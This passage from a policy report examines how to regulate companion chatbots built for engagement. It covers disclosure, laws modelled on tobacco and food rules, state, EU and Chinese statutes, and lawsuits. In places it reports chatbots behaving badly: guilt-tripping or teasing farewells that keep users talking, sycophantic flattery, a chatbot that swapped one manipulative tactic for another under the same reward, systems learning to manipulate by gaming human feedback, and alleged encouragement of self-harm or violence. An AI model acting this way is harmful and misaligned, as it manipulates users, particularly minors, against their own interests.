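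| Effects on users | The share of test answers that follow company policy | Regret, failed attempts to cut down and satisfaction some weeks later, with response rates |
| Age groups | The app has protections for teenagers | The same results for younger teenagers, older teenagers and adults, and how the company worked out their ages |
| Outside access | A summary written by the company | Permission for independent researchers to test the reward model and repeat the analysis |

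How the company estimates users' ages affects the results for each age group. If 20% of teenagers and 10% of adults regret their use, but a quarter of the accounts it marks as teenagers' belong to adults, the company will report 17.5% for teenagers and understate the gap between the groups.

Outside access is the hardest item to obtain, and it makes the others credible. Shen, Liu and colleagues point out that it is very hard to verify what went into a model by examining only the finished product. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise want any disclosure of a chatbot's purpose to be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport that purpose.

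JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, argues for mandatory transparency. It finds little evidence yet that particular design features cause harm across the population, and attributes this partly to a lack of independent testing and incident reports. It also cites the example of social media, where voluntary commitments mostly failed and missing data delayed action. This is a good argument for disclosure, because a government can reasonably ask for data before it knows whether a product is harmful, but needs more evidence to ban a feature.

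### Trade secrets, privacy and compelled speech

A company can fairly object to publishing its reward model or the exact weights it uses, since competitors could copy them. Naming the signals reveals much less. Meta's engineers have already published how they trained AI characters for engagement, so at least one large company was willing to disclose this kind of information. A regulator could see the exact weights in confidence while the public gets the list of signals. Some test questions should also stay secret, so that developers can't train their models on them.

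Privacy is a stronger objection, because a chatbot's logs contain what users confided. But most of the table needs only totals, and companies could withhold figures for groups so small that the figures might identify someone. Researchers who need to read conversations could ask users for consent or work inside the company's systems without taking copies away. Reporting by age is harder, because a company that wants reliable ages may have to ask for identity documents. A rule meant to protect teenagers could therefore make everyone hand over more personal data.

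In the United States, companies can also argue that a compulsory warning violates their right to free speech. Courts are more willing to accept required statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". *Food Litigation Watch* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond that was later updated, describes a Texas law requiring warnings on food that contains any of 44 ingredients. In February 2026, a federal court barred the state from enforcing the law against the trade associations that had sued, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. In a case about health warnings on adult websites, an appeals court noted that the government could run an information campaign instead.

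A label calling a chatbot addictive would be easy to attack on these grounds, because experts dispute whether chatbots are addictive. A sentence from the company's own records would be harder to challenge, for example that the company chooses between versions of the chatbot partly by how often people return. It would also tell users something about the chatbot's purpose, the kind of information that made a difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Nobody has tested whether such a disclosure would change how people use a companion chatbot.

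## Which laws and regulations apply?

Governments can require companies to disclose what they do, and they can also restrict the product itself, as they did with cigarettes. Most of the new chatbot laws require notices or forbid certain replies to children, and very few deal with what a company trains its chatbot to achieve.

### Which tobacco measures worked

According to Milbank Quarterly's webinar slides, two-fifths of American adults smoked in 1964, when people could smoke and companies could advertise everywhere, compared with fewer than 12% in 2022. The slides mark the main laws on a graph of cigarette consumption. The graph shows the order of events, but it can't separate the effect of one law from that of another, or from the effect of people's growing knowledge of the risks.

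The evidence is strongest for tobacco taxes, because many countries and states raised them at different times and smoking fell as prices rose. The World Health Organization usually estimates that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 4% in rich countries. Officials can collect the tax without a theory of addiction because they only have to count cigarettes.

The evidence on smoke-free places is good but less consistent. In a 2002 BMJ paper, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz combined 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces. They found that the share of workers who smoked fell by 3.8 percentage points and that those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. A 2016 Cochrane review found that national bans improved heart health, but the evidence was mixed on whether fewer people smoked.

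Advertising limits seem to work only when they are broad. In a 2000 study of 22 rich countries, Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking, while partial bans had little or no effect, probably because companies moved their spending to advertising that was still legal. The American ban of 1971 covered only television and radio.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to regulate cigarettes. It banned all flavours except tobacco and menthol, as well as descriptions such as "light". Charles Courtemanche and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the flavour ban made adolescents 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes, but some switched to menthol cigarettes or cigars.

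The Act also lets the FDA reduce nicotine in cigarettes, though not to zero. This is the nearest tobacco equivalent to regulating what a chatbot is trained for, because it limits what makes the product reinforcing. Eric Donny and colleagues tested lower nicotine levels in a six-week trial of 840 smokers, published in 2015. People given cigarettes with very little nicotine smoked about 15 a day, compared with 21 for those given ordinary-strength cigarettes. The FDA did not formally propose a limit until January 2025, more than 15 years after Congress gave it the power.

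### What governments have tried on food

Taxes on sugary drinks have the strongest record here too. After Philadelphia introduced a tax of 1.5 cents an ounce in 2017, sales of taxed drinks in the city's large shops fell by 51%. Christina Roberto and colleagues put the net fall at 38% after counting extra sales just outside the city. Britain's levy, which began in 2018, rises with a drink's sugar content, so a manufacturer can avoid it by using less sugar. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that the share of drinks above the levy's lower sugar threshold fell by about 34 percentage points compared with the earlier trend. These studies measured purchases and recipes, and the effects on health are less certain.

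The evidence for limits on marketing is weaker. After London's transport authority removed advertisements for unhealthy food in 2019, researchers estimated that households bought about 1,000 fewer calories of such food a week than they would have otherwise. That estimate relies on comparing them with households in northern England, which may have differed in other ways.

Sugar is easy to tax because a laboratory can measure it, but no laboratory test measures how processed a food is. In October 2025 California became the first American state to define ultra-processed food in law, for use in schools. A product counts if it contains certain additives, such as emulsifiers or flavour enhancers, and also either is high in saturated fat, sodium or added sugar, or contains a substance such as a non-nutritive sweetener. A product is high in added sugar if at least 10% of its calories come from it.

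Even this definition covers more foods than legislators wanted to ban. Under the law, the state's health department must decide by mid-2028 which of these foods are "of concern", and schools have until 2035 to stop selling those. A legislature that wants to regulate craving therefore has to choose a measurable proxy for it, then decide which products the proxy wrongly includes or leaves out.

### Which chatbots count

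Chatbot laws have the same difficulty. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 American states by late August, and their definitions of a chatbot differed widely.

California's first law on the subject, SB 243, covers systems that can sustain a relationship over several conversations and address a user's social or emotional needs (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*, 2025). It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, along with most video game characters and simple voice assistants (California Legislature, *SB 243*). Oregon's definition is narrower and covers only systems that remember their users, ask them unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that never asks about feelings unprompted would probably fall outside it.

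New York's newest law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, and exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't discuss other topics. China's rules apply only to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants and educational tools.

A narrow definition avoids regulating useful tools but may miss the chatbots that people confide in. In Kirk's British sample, most people who sought companionship from AI used a general-purpose chatbot. JCOTS concludes that lawmakers can't meaningfully separate "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. It suggests exempting products that have passed a risk assessment, or that can't hold long or continuing conversations, regardless of their stated purpose.

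The main rules are as follows:

| Rule | What it requires or forbids | Whom it protects | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Everyone | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Applies since February 2025 |
| New York's companion law | A crisis protocol; notices at the start and every three hours | All users of AI companions | Attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
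| California SB 243 | A notice where people might be misled; a suicide protocol; extra duties towards known minors | Users of companion chatbots | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026, partly superseded |
| China's interim measures | No inducing addiction; reminders; an easy exit | Users of emotional services, with more protection for minors | Fines of up to RMB 200,000; orders to stop the service | In force since July 2026 |
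| Washington HB 2225 | Regular notices; no manipulative engagement of minors | Users of AI companions | Private suits | From January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | No rewards meant to prolong minors' use; no guilt when they leave | Mostly minors | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | From January 2027 |
| New York S 9051-B | Twelve kinds of unsafe feature | Minors | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | From January 2027 |
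| California SB 1119 | Time limits, banned replies, risk assessments and audits | Minors | Up to $15,000 per child for each violation; suits for actual harm | Mostly from July 2027 |

### Notices and age checks

Notices are the most common requirement and the easiest for companies to meet. SB 243 requires operators to remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and several states copied it. Few people would ever see a reminder at that interval, since even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Washington requires hourly notices telling minors that the chatbot isn't human, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The experiments on labels suggest that such notices are unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

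Rules for minors are stricter. China forbids companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members, and requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses other services of this kind. California's SB 1119 requires companies to either find out users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. New York allows the restricted features only if the company has used an approved age check and doesn't know the user to be a minor, so an adult who refuses the check would get the children's version.

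American legislators have focused on minors partly for political reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for protecting children, as JCOTS explains. Adults report the same emotional harms, however, and the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o included paying adult subscribers. In most of these states, adults get a notice and a suicide protocol but no protection against a chatbot that pleads with them not to leave the conversation.

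### Banned features

Washington's and Oregon's laws have strong rules against manipulative engagement and SB 243 does not, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington's rule covers romantic bonding with minors and requests for gifts or purchases to keep a relationship going. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), an operator must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing loneliness or distress when a minor wants to leave, spend less time with it or delete an account. Such expressions closely match the farewells that De Freitas's team found, and an auditor can test for them with scripted goodbyes. Oregon's ban might not cover the most effective farewell in those experiments, a hint that the companion has "one more thing" to say, because it works through curiosity rather than guilt.

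California's SB 1119 has the longest list. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as one of 13 bills on children's safety online, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. It takes its name, Adam's Law, from Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text published by CalMatters (2026) replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with stricter ones. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of these things with a child:

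- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming to be capable of emotion

By default, the chatbot can't send a child push notifications or carry memories from one conversation to the next, although the memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and over. A child can use the chatbot for up to an hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child could spend two hours with each of three companies' chatbots.

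A companion law, AB 1709, applies the same approach to social media. It requires platforms either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to under-16s or to bar those users.

Bans on particular features are relatively easy to enforce because anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot has them. But a company that still trains its chatbot to increase use may find a substitute, as tobacco companies did when they could no longer advertise on television. Training can also produce a substitute without anyone choosing it. Williams's chatbot, for example, replaced one manipulative tactic with another because the reward stayed the same.

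### Rules on what the chatbot is optimised for

That is the best argument for regulating the optimisation target, meaning whatever the company's training and launch decisions reward. Such a rule might bar a company from rewarding a chatbot for keeping a child in conversation, whatever words the chatbot uses. Gluck and Fryc's tracker has a column for "user engagement optimization", but the column mostly covers conduct such as discouraging breaks or rewarding long sessions. A chatbot could avoid all such conduct and still have been trained on data about which replies kept people talking.

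A Tennessee bill came closest to regulating training directly. As introduced, it would have made it a crime to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation. Healthcare Law Insights describes the House version, under which violations would have been a Class A felony and violators would have owed the people they harmed either $150,000 in set damages or actual damages, plus punitive damages. Because the bill banned a use, emotional support, rather than a harmful way of rewarding the AI, it would have covered a developer training a chatbot to help people cope with grief. Legislators replaced the text. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026), the law the governor signed in May 2026 only orders a study of AI, due by the end of January 2027.

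Oregon's law has the clearest American rule about a company's purpose. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to avoid giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with a companion chatbot. This covers daily login rewards and praise meant to keep a child chatting. The rule doesn't forbid companies from training a chatbot on time spent, as long as the training doesn't produce a system of rewards or affirmations.

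New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), forbids chatbots from giving minors outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The wording is awkward because companies optimise models, not single outputs. It seems to allow optimisation for engagement as long as safety comes first. The guardrails are apparently the product's own, so the rule would restrict a company with weak guardrails less. A separate clause bans flattery and sycophancy outright, whatever their cause.

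China's measures regulate what services are designed to do, and they protect adults as well. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rule as a ban on designing services to replace real social interaction, "control users' psychology, or induce addiction". Another article of the measures forbids catering to users excessively. When someone shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI and display the time after every two consecutive hours. Providers must also end a conversation promptly when the user asks to leave.

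Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that have the "objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or hardship. The word "effect" makes the rule broader than Oregon's. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission accepted that a system might learn to manipulate people by gaming human feedback, without its developer intending it. But significant harm is a high threshold. In De Freitas's experiments, the most effective farewell kept people for about 80 extra seconds, which would hardly meet it.

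The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act against dark patterns and addictive design, and in its work programme it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act can't bind companies for some time.

### Proving a breach

A regulator enforcing Oregon's wording would need evidence of the company's purpose, which the chatbot's answers can't provide. Written instructions like xAI's, which called for leaving users "wanting more", would be close to direct proof if a company used them with minors. OpenAI's April 2025 update would be much harder to prosecute, because nobody at the company seems to have asked for flattery.

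It is also unclear whose purpose counts when no employee chose the tactic. If a company always released the version that children used longest, a court might infer the purpose from that pattern, even if no memo stated it. The company could answer that those versions were more useful. The regulator would then need evidence such as regret surveys, if the company had run any.

Under New York's clause, the attorney general could compare a company's written safety rules with what its chatbot said, then test whether the reward model favours the offending reply. That test requires access to the reward model, and the law doesn't provide for routine audits. Under California's SB 1119, routine audits begin in 2029. An independent auditor will check whether companies meet the law's listed duties and will have access to the documents needed for that, but those duties don't cover user signals in training.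 The public will see only a high-level summary, and the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it for cause.

China requires providers to submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, which is relevant to addiction but can't prove that anyone designed the service to be addictive. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, says in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that regulators still need to turn the principles into product-design rules that an auditor can check.

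A law could forbid companies to use time spent, message counts or return visits from children's accounts to train a model or choose between versions. An inspector could check compliance in the training code and launch records without having to determine the company's intent. But a company could evade the rule by paying annotators to rank answers by how engaging they seem, a method Meta has used. The rule also wouldn't remove flattery that came from example answers, where Yang and colleagues found most of it. And it could stop a company from noticing that children had given up on a tutoring feature because it was bad.

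### The FTC and Congress

The US government is better equipped to find out what companies optimise for than to restrict it. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and make money from engagement. Such an inquiry doesn't prohibit anything, but companies have to answer, and the FTC can use it to obtain internal records that state regulators would need. In August 2026, Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) still listed the inquiry without any findings.

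Congress had not passed a chatbot law by then. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House, would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human and suggest a break after three hours. The Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act had passed committee in the Senate. The GUARD Act would go furthest by barring minors from AI companions and requiring age verification. The SAFE BOTs Act would require a four-year study of how chatbots affect children's mental health.

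The SAFE BOTs Act would also stop states from legislating on the same matters. A single national rule would be simpler for companies. But if Congress required only notices and break reminders, the law could displace stronger state rules before anyone learned whether those rules worked.

### Free speech

Any of the American laws could conflict with the First Amendment. JCOTS reports an unresolved debate over whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, and users may have their own right to hear it. Being a minor doesn't remove that right. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

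A ban on flattery is vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it depends on what the chatbot says. Time limits and rules about training signals look safer, since they apply whatever the conversation is about. A company could still argue that choosing what to reward resembles an editor's choice of what to publish. For adults, JCOTS suggests default settings instead of bans. Chatbots would limit sycophancy and avoid romantic conversation unless the user changed the settings.

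### Useful products and vague terms

The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. A language model can produce almost anything, so no developer could easily promise that its chatbot was incapable of these harms. Newsom vetoed this earlier bill in 2025 because he feared it might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. SB 1119 instead requires companies to take reasonable measures, so a company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally fails.

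The Business Council, a business group, made a similar complaint about New York's legislation, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would effectively cut minors off from educational and general-purpose tools. The final text partly supports that worry. It bars outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions even when the user asks for them, so a chatbot that tells a pupil "I prefer your second introduction" may break the law. It also bars chatbots from using information about personal matters that they learned more than 12 hours earlier. That would make it harder to exploit a lonely teenager's confidences, but it might also keep a tutoring chatbot from taking account of a pupil's anxiety about exams.

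Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, considers New York's and California's laws the most comprehensive so far. But she told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is almost as unclear. The same enthusiastic words would be normal about a nine-year-old's first poem but dangerous about a 17-year-old's plan to leave school. Common measures of sycophancy can't reliably settle such cases, because they also count tact as sycophancy. New York's attorney general can write more detailed rules, which may help, but many other states have no technical agency to clarify their laws.

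Some critics object to chatbot bills in general. IAPP's *A view from DC* remarks that these bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". That criticism is fair for rules that forbid all emotional support, such as Tennessee's original bill, but weaker for a rule that a chatbot must let people leave.

### Large and small companies

Large companies can afford rules that might ruin a small one. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion, but 20% for one that earns $1 million. OpenAI supported SB 1119, according to Lecher. Its support may reflect a real interest in safety, but OpenAI can also bear the cost of complying more easily than a new competitor can.

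In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition of business groups called the March version of the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. By September, the bill no longer contained punitive damages, a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors, or an annual public report on the audits.

Penalties also affect companies differently. If a careless violation of SB 1119 affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty of $5,000 per child would total $50 million, enough to close many start-ups. China's largest fine under its measures is about $30,000, which a big company would barely notice, although an order to stop the service would matter a great deal.

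California exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. This protects small developers from a heavy cost, but many companies that make companion apps are probably below that limit, and Character.AI was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026. The exemption may therefore delay audits longest for apps built to create attachment. A legislature could instead base the threshold on the number of children who use a product, or pay for small companies' audits.

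## What have courts made of claims that products are designed to addict?

People who think a product has harmed them don't need a new statute to sue its maker. They have mostly relied on four older legal theories:

- Failure to warn: the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users.
- Defective design: the product was more dangerous than it needed to be, usually because a safer design was feasible.
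- Deception: the company misled people about the product, for example by calling it safe.
- Public nuisance: the company's conduct harmed a whole community, and it should pay to put that right.

An injured person who sues over a missing warning or a bad design has to prove that the product caused the injury, but a government that sues for deception or public nuisance often doesn't have to prove how any one person fell ill.

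### Failure to warn: why smokers lost for forty years

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies fought off hundreds of suits without paying damages. At first they argued that they could not have known smoking caused cancer. After a federal warning appeared on packets in 1966, they argued that smokers knew the danger and had chosen to smoke. They also made the suits so long and expensive that many plaintiffs gave up.

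Rose Cipollone, who had lung cancer, sued the tobacco company Liggett and two others in 1983. In 1988 a jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but awarded nothing for that because it considered her 80% responsible. It awarded her widower $400,000 over health claims in Liggett's advertising, but an appeals court overturned the award. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that federal labelling law blocked claims that cigarette advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, though smokers could still sue for fraud. The family then dropped the case.

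Tobacco companies had come to use the warning on the packet as a defence. A chatbot company could try something similar with the notices that new state laws require, arguing that users knew they were talking to a machine.

### Deception: the states' suits

Mississippi tried a different approach in 1994, when it sued tobacco companies for what it had spent treating sick smokers. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. The state could also estimate its costs from statistics instead of proving why each patient fell ill, and leaked company documents strengthened its case. Other states followed, and four settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement, in which the companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising with cartoon characters and on most billboards.

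The settlement included no finding that the companies had broken the law, but a court made one in 2006, in the federal government's racketeering case. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease and addiction. She also found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction while denying it. An earlier appeals ruling stopped her from making them give up past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections and stop calling cigarettes "light".

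States have sued chatbot companies mainly over deception. Kentucky first sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had misled families about the safety of an app designed to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. The company says it prioritises safety. Its bankruptcy need not end the case, because American law generally lets states keep enforcing consumer protection rules against a bankrupt company. Collecting a penalty is harder, however.

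On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. The state wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that it made unfounded claims about safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse the company of creating a façade of safety with measures such as its 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Compulsive use is only a small part of these cases, since most of their examples of harm involve suicide, violence, delusions or dangerous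 medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

A court can decide whether a company misled parents without deciding whether chatbots are addictive. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms, Fox Business reported in *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. But courts often treat vague boasts as ordinary sales talk, and a company that promised very little would be harder to sue for deception, however compulsive its product.

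### Martinez v. Kraft Heinz

The first big injury suit over ultra-processed food failed because the plaintiff could not connect his illness to particular products. Doctors diagnosed Bryce Martinez with type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16. In December 2024 he sued eleven food companies, alleging that they had used the tobacco industry's methods to make addictive food and market it to children. His lawyers compared the case to the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

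Judge Mia Roberts Perez dismissed *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz Company, Inc* in August 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so she did not decide whether the food was addictive or harmful. She explained that a plaintiff needs both general causation, meaning that the product can cause the illness, and specific causation, meaning that it did cause this person's illness (Perez, 2025).

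The complaint had 668 paragraphs but only nine allegations about Martinez himself. It did not specify what he ate, how much or when. His lawyers listed more than 100 brands, and one of them, Gerber, had at least 246 products. Perez wrote that she was "deeply concerned" about how companies create and market such food, but that the law required more than a possibility that it had made him ill.

Martinez's lawyers filed a new 437-page complaint naming 179 products that he had allegedly eaten between 2009 and 2021, with rough frequencies for some. On 30 June 2026 Perez rejected this complaint too. Agneshwar and Wiesner (2026), in *UPF Litigation Update*, explain that she applied the "but-for" test, which asks whether he would have become ill without a given product or company. Nothing in the complaint suggested that removing any one product or company would have changed the outcome.

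This test is hard to meet when many products each contribute a little. Suppose that a person falls ill after eating 1,000 units of a harmful ingredient, and that Martinez ate 1,790 units, 10 from each of the 179 products. If he had avoided any one product, he would still have eaten 1,780 units and fallen ill. Removing all of one company's products would usually make no difference either. Every company could then escape liability even if their products together caused the disease.

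Courts have two ways round this problem, and Martinez tried both. Arnold & Porter's *Attempt to Amend in the First UPF Personal Injury Suit Fails* (2026) traces them to Californian cases:

- In alternative liability, a court can hold several defendants responsible when one of them certainly caused the harm but nobody can tell which. The original case involved two hunters who fired at the same time and a man hit by one of the shots.
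- In market-share liability, each company pays according to its share of sales. A court first allowed this for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug that many companies made to the same formula.

Perez ruled that neither applied, because the 179 foods had different ingredients and Martinez had not alleged that they were equally harmful.

Smokers with lung cancer have much stronger statistics. If people who use a product have RR times the risk of people who don't, and the product really causes the extra cases, the chance that it caused a typical user's illness is:

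(RR − 1)/RR

A long-term smoker is roughly 20 times as likely to get lung cancer as someone who never smoked. That is a relative risk (RR) of 20, which means about a 95% chance that smoking caused a given smoker's lung cancer. If a food raised the risk of diabetes by half, the RR would be 1.5, and the chance that the food caused a given person's diabetes would be only 33%. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so some American judges look for an RR above 2, which puts the chance above 50%. Perez did not rely on this calculation, but it shows why a real effect across a population may not be enough to win one person's case.

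Martinez can't amend his complaint again, according to *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive* (Zimmerman, 2026). *Lawyers seek revival of failed UPF lawsuit against Big Food* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that his lawyers appealed in July 2026, so a federal appeals court can review the ruling. Seven other injury suits were pending that month. Muthusami, the plaintiff in one of them, has narrowed the claim to a single disease and about 80 products.

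Agneshwar and Wiesner think specific causation will probably defeat any suit that combines so many products and companies. They defend companies in product liability cases, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Perez's reasoning supports it. A plaintiff who ate mostly one company's products would have a better chance.

### Public nuisance: San Francisco's suit

San Francisco's City Attorney sued ten food companies on 2 December 2025, with Martinez's law firm among the city's lawyers. The San Francisco City Attorney (2025) alleges that tobacco companies used what they knew about addiction to design food, and that the rest of the industry copied them. The city also alleges that executives knew of the harm, citing a 1999 meeting at which Michael Mudd, a vice-president of Kraft (then owned by Philip Morris), warned the heads of other food companies that the toll on public health rivalled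 that of tobacco.

The city relies on California's laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. It doesn't have to show that a particular child ate a particular cereal and developed diabetes. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The “Food Wars” and the Courts, Part II* explains that California defines a nuisance as something injurious to health that affects a considerable number of people at once. The city wants the companies to pay for public education and to help distribute unprocessed food. It also seeks financial penalties and limits on marketing to children.

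Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. California courts ordered companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes under nuisance law, and the case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. One defendant, ConAgra, had inherited a paint maker's liabilities and is now among the food companies San Francisco is suing. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Similarly, the food industry's trade association says companies that follow federal safety and labelling rules should not be liable for a nuisance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond*.

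The city still has to prove that the food can cause disease, and it may have to explain how much of the damage each company did. In *A Second Bite at the (Candied) Apple* (2025), Arnold & Porter nevertheless considers this kind of suit a far greater risk to food companies than injury claims.

So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court, arguing that San Francisco, not California, was the real plaintiff because the city would receive any penalties. The federal judge sent it back to state court on 23 April 2026, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California suit over ultraprocessed foods sent back to state court* (2026). In the latest reported ruling, in August, the city failed to recover what it had spent on staying in state court, according to O'Brien's *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*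 (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the companies created a nuisance.

### Defective design: social media

The closest precedent for a case about an addictive chatbot is a Los Angeles trial in which a jury held Meta and Google responsible for harm to one user. Kaley G.M., who was 20 when the trial ended, said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health and had features designed to maximise young people's use.

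On 25 March 2026 the jury found for her. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors found that the company had been negligent in designing or operating the service, that its negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, and that the company knew or should have known of the danger to minors. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from Google, and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal. The jury split 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages. A civil verdict in California requires at least nine votes.

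The jury therefore divided responsibility for an injury with several possible causes, as Martinez had wanted a jury to do. But it divided responsibility between two services after a full trial, while Perez was deciding whether a complaint about 179 products could go ahead. The legal test also differed. In California, a substantial factor need not be the only or even the main cause, although a company usually isn't liable if the same harm would have happened without its conduct.

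The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to cause compulsive use by children and had lied about the risks. After about a week, Meta agreed to settle with 48 states without admitting wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

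- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., also under a parent's control
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes
- an option to see a feed that isn't personalised

Meta also agreed to an independent auditor. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if other platforms agree to similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The lower figure equals about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Meta argues that TikTok and YouTube should adopt the same measures because teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. Meta is right that this could weaken the limits, but making part of the payment depend on other platforms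 also delays that part.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. In an interview for *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026), he compared the agreement's time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. His objection to the time limit would apply equally to the two-hour limit in California's new chatbot law.

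Neither outcome binds a court hearing a chatbot case. The Los Angeles verdict applies to one person, and a settlement is not a ruling on the law. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. Still, the verdict shows that a jury can blame design for compulsive use, and the settlement shows that a company may accept limits on its design rather than wait for a verdict.

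### Design claims against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia brought the first major case over a chatbot's design in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem like real people, drawn him into sexualised conversations and left out safeguards that would have protected a child. Other families also sued. One family in Texas said a chatbot had suggested to their teenage son that killing his parents was an understandable reaction to limits on his screen time.

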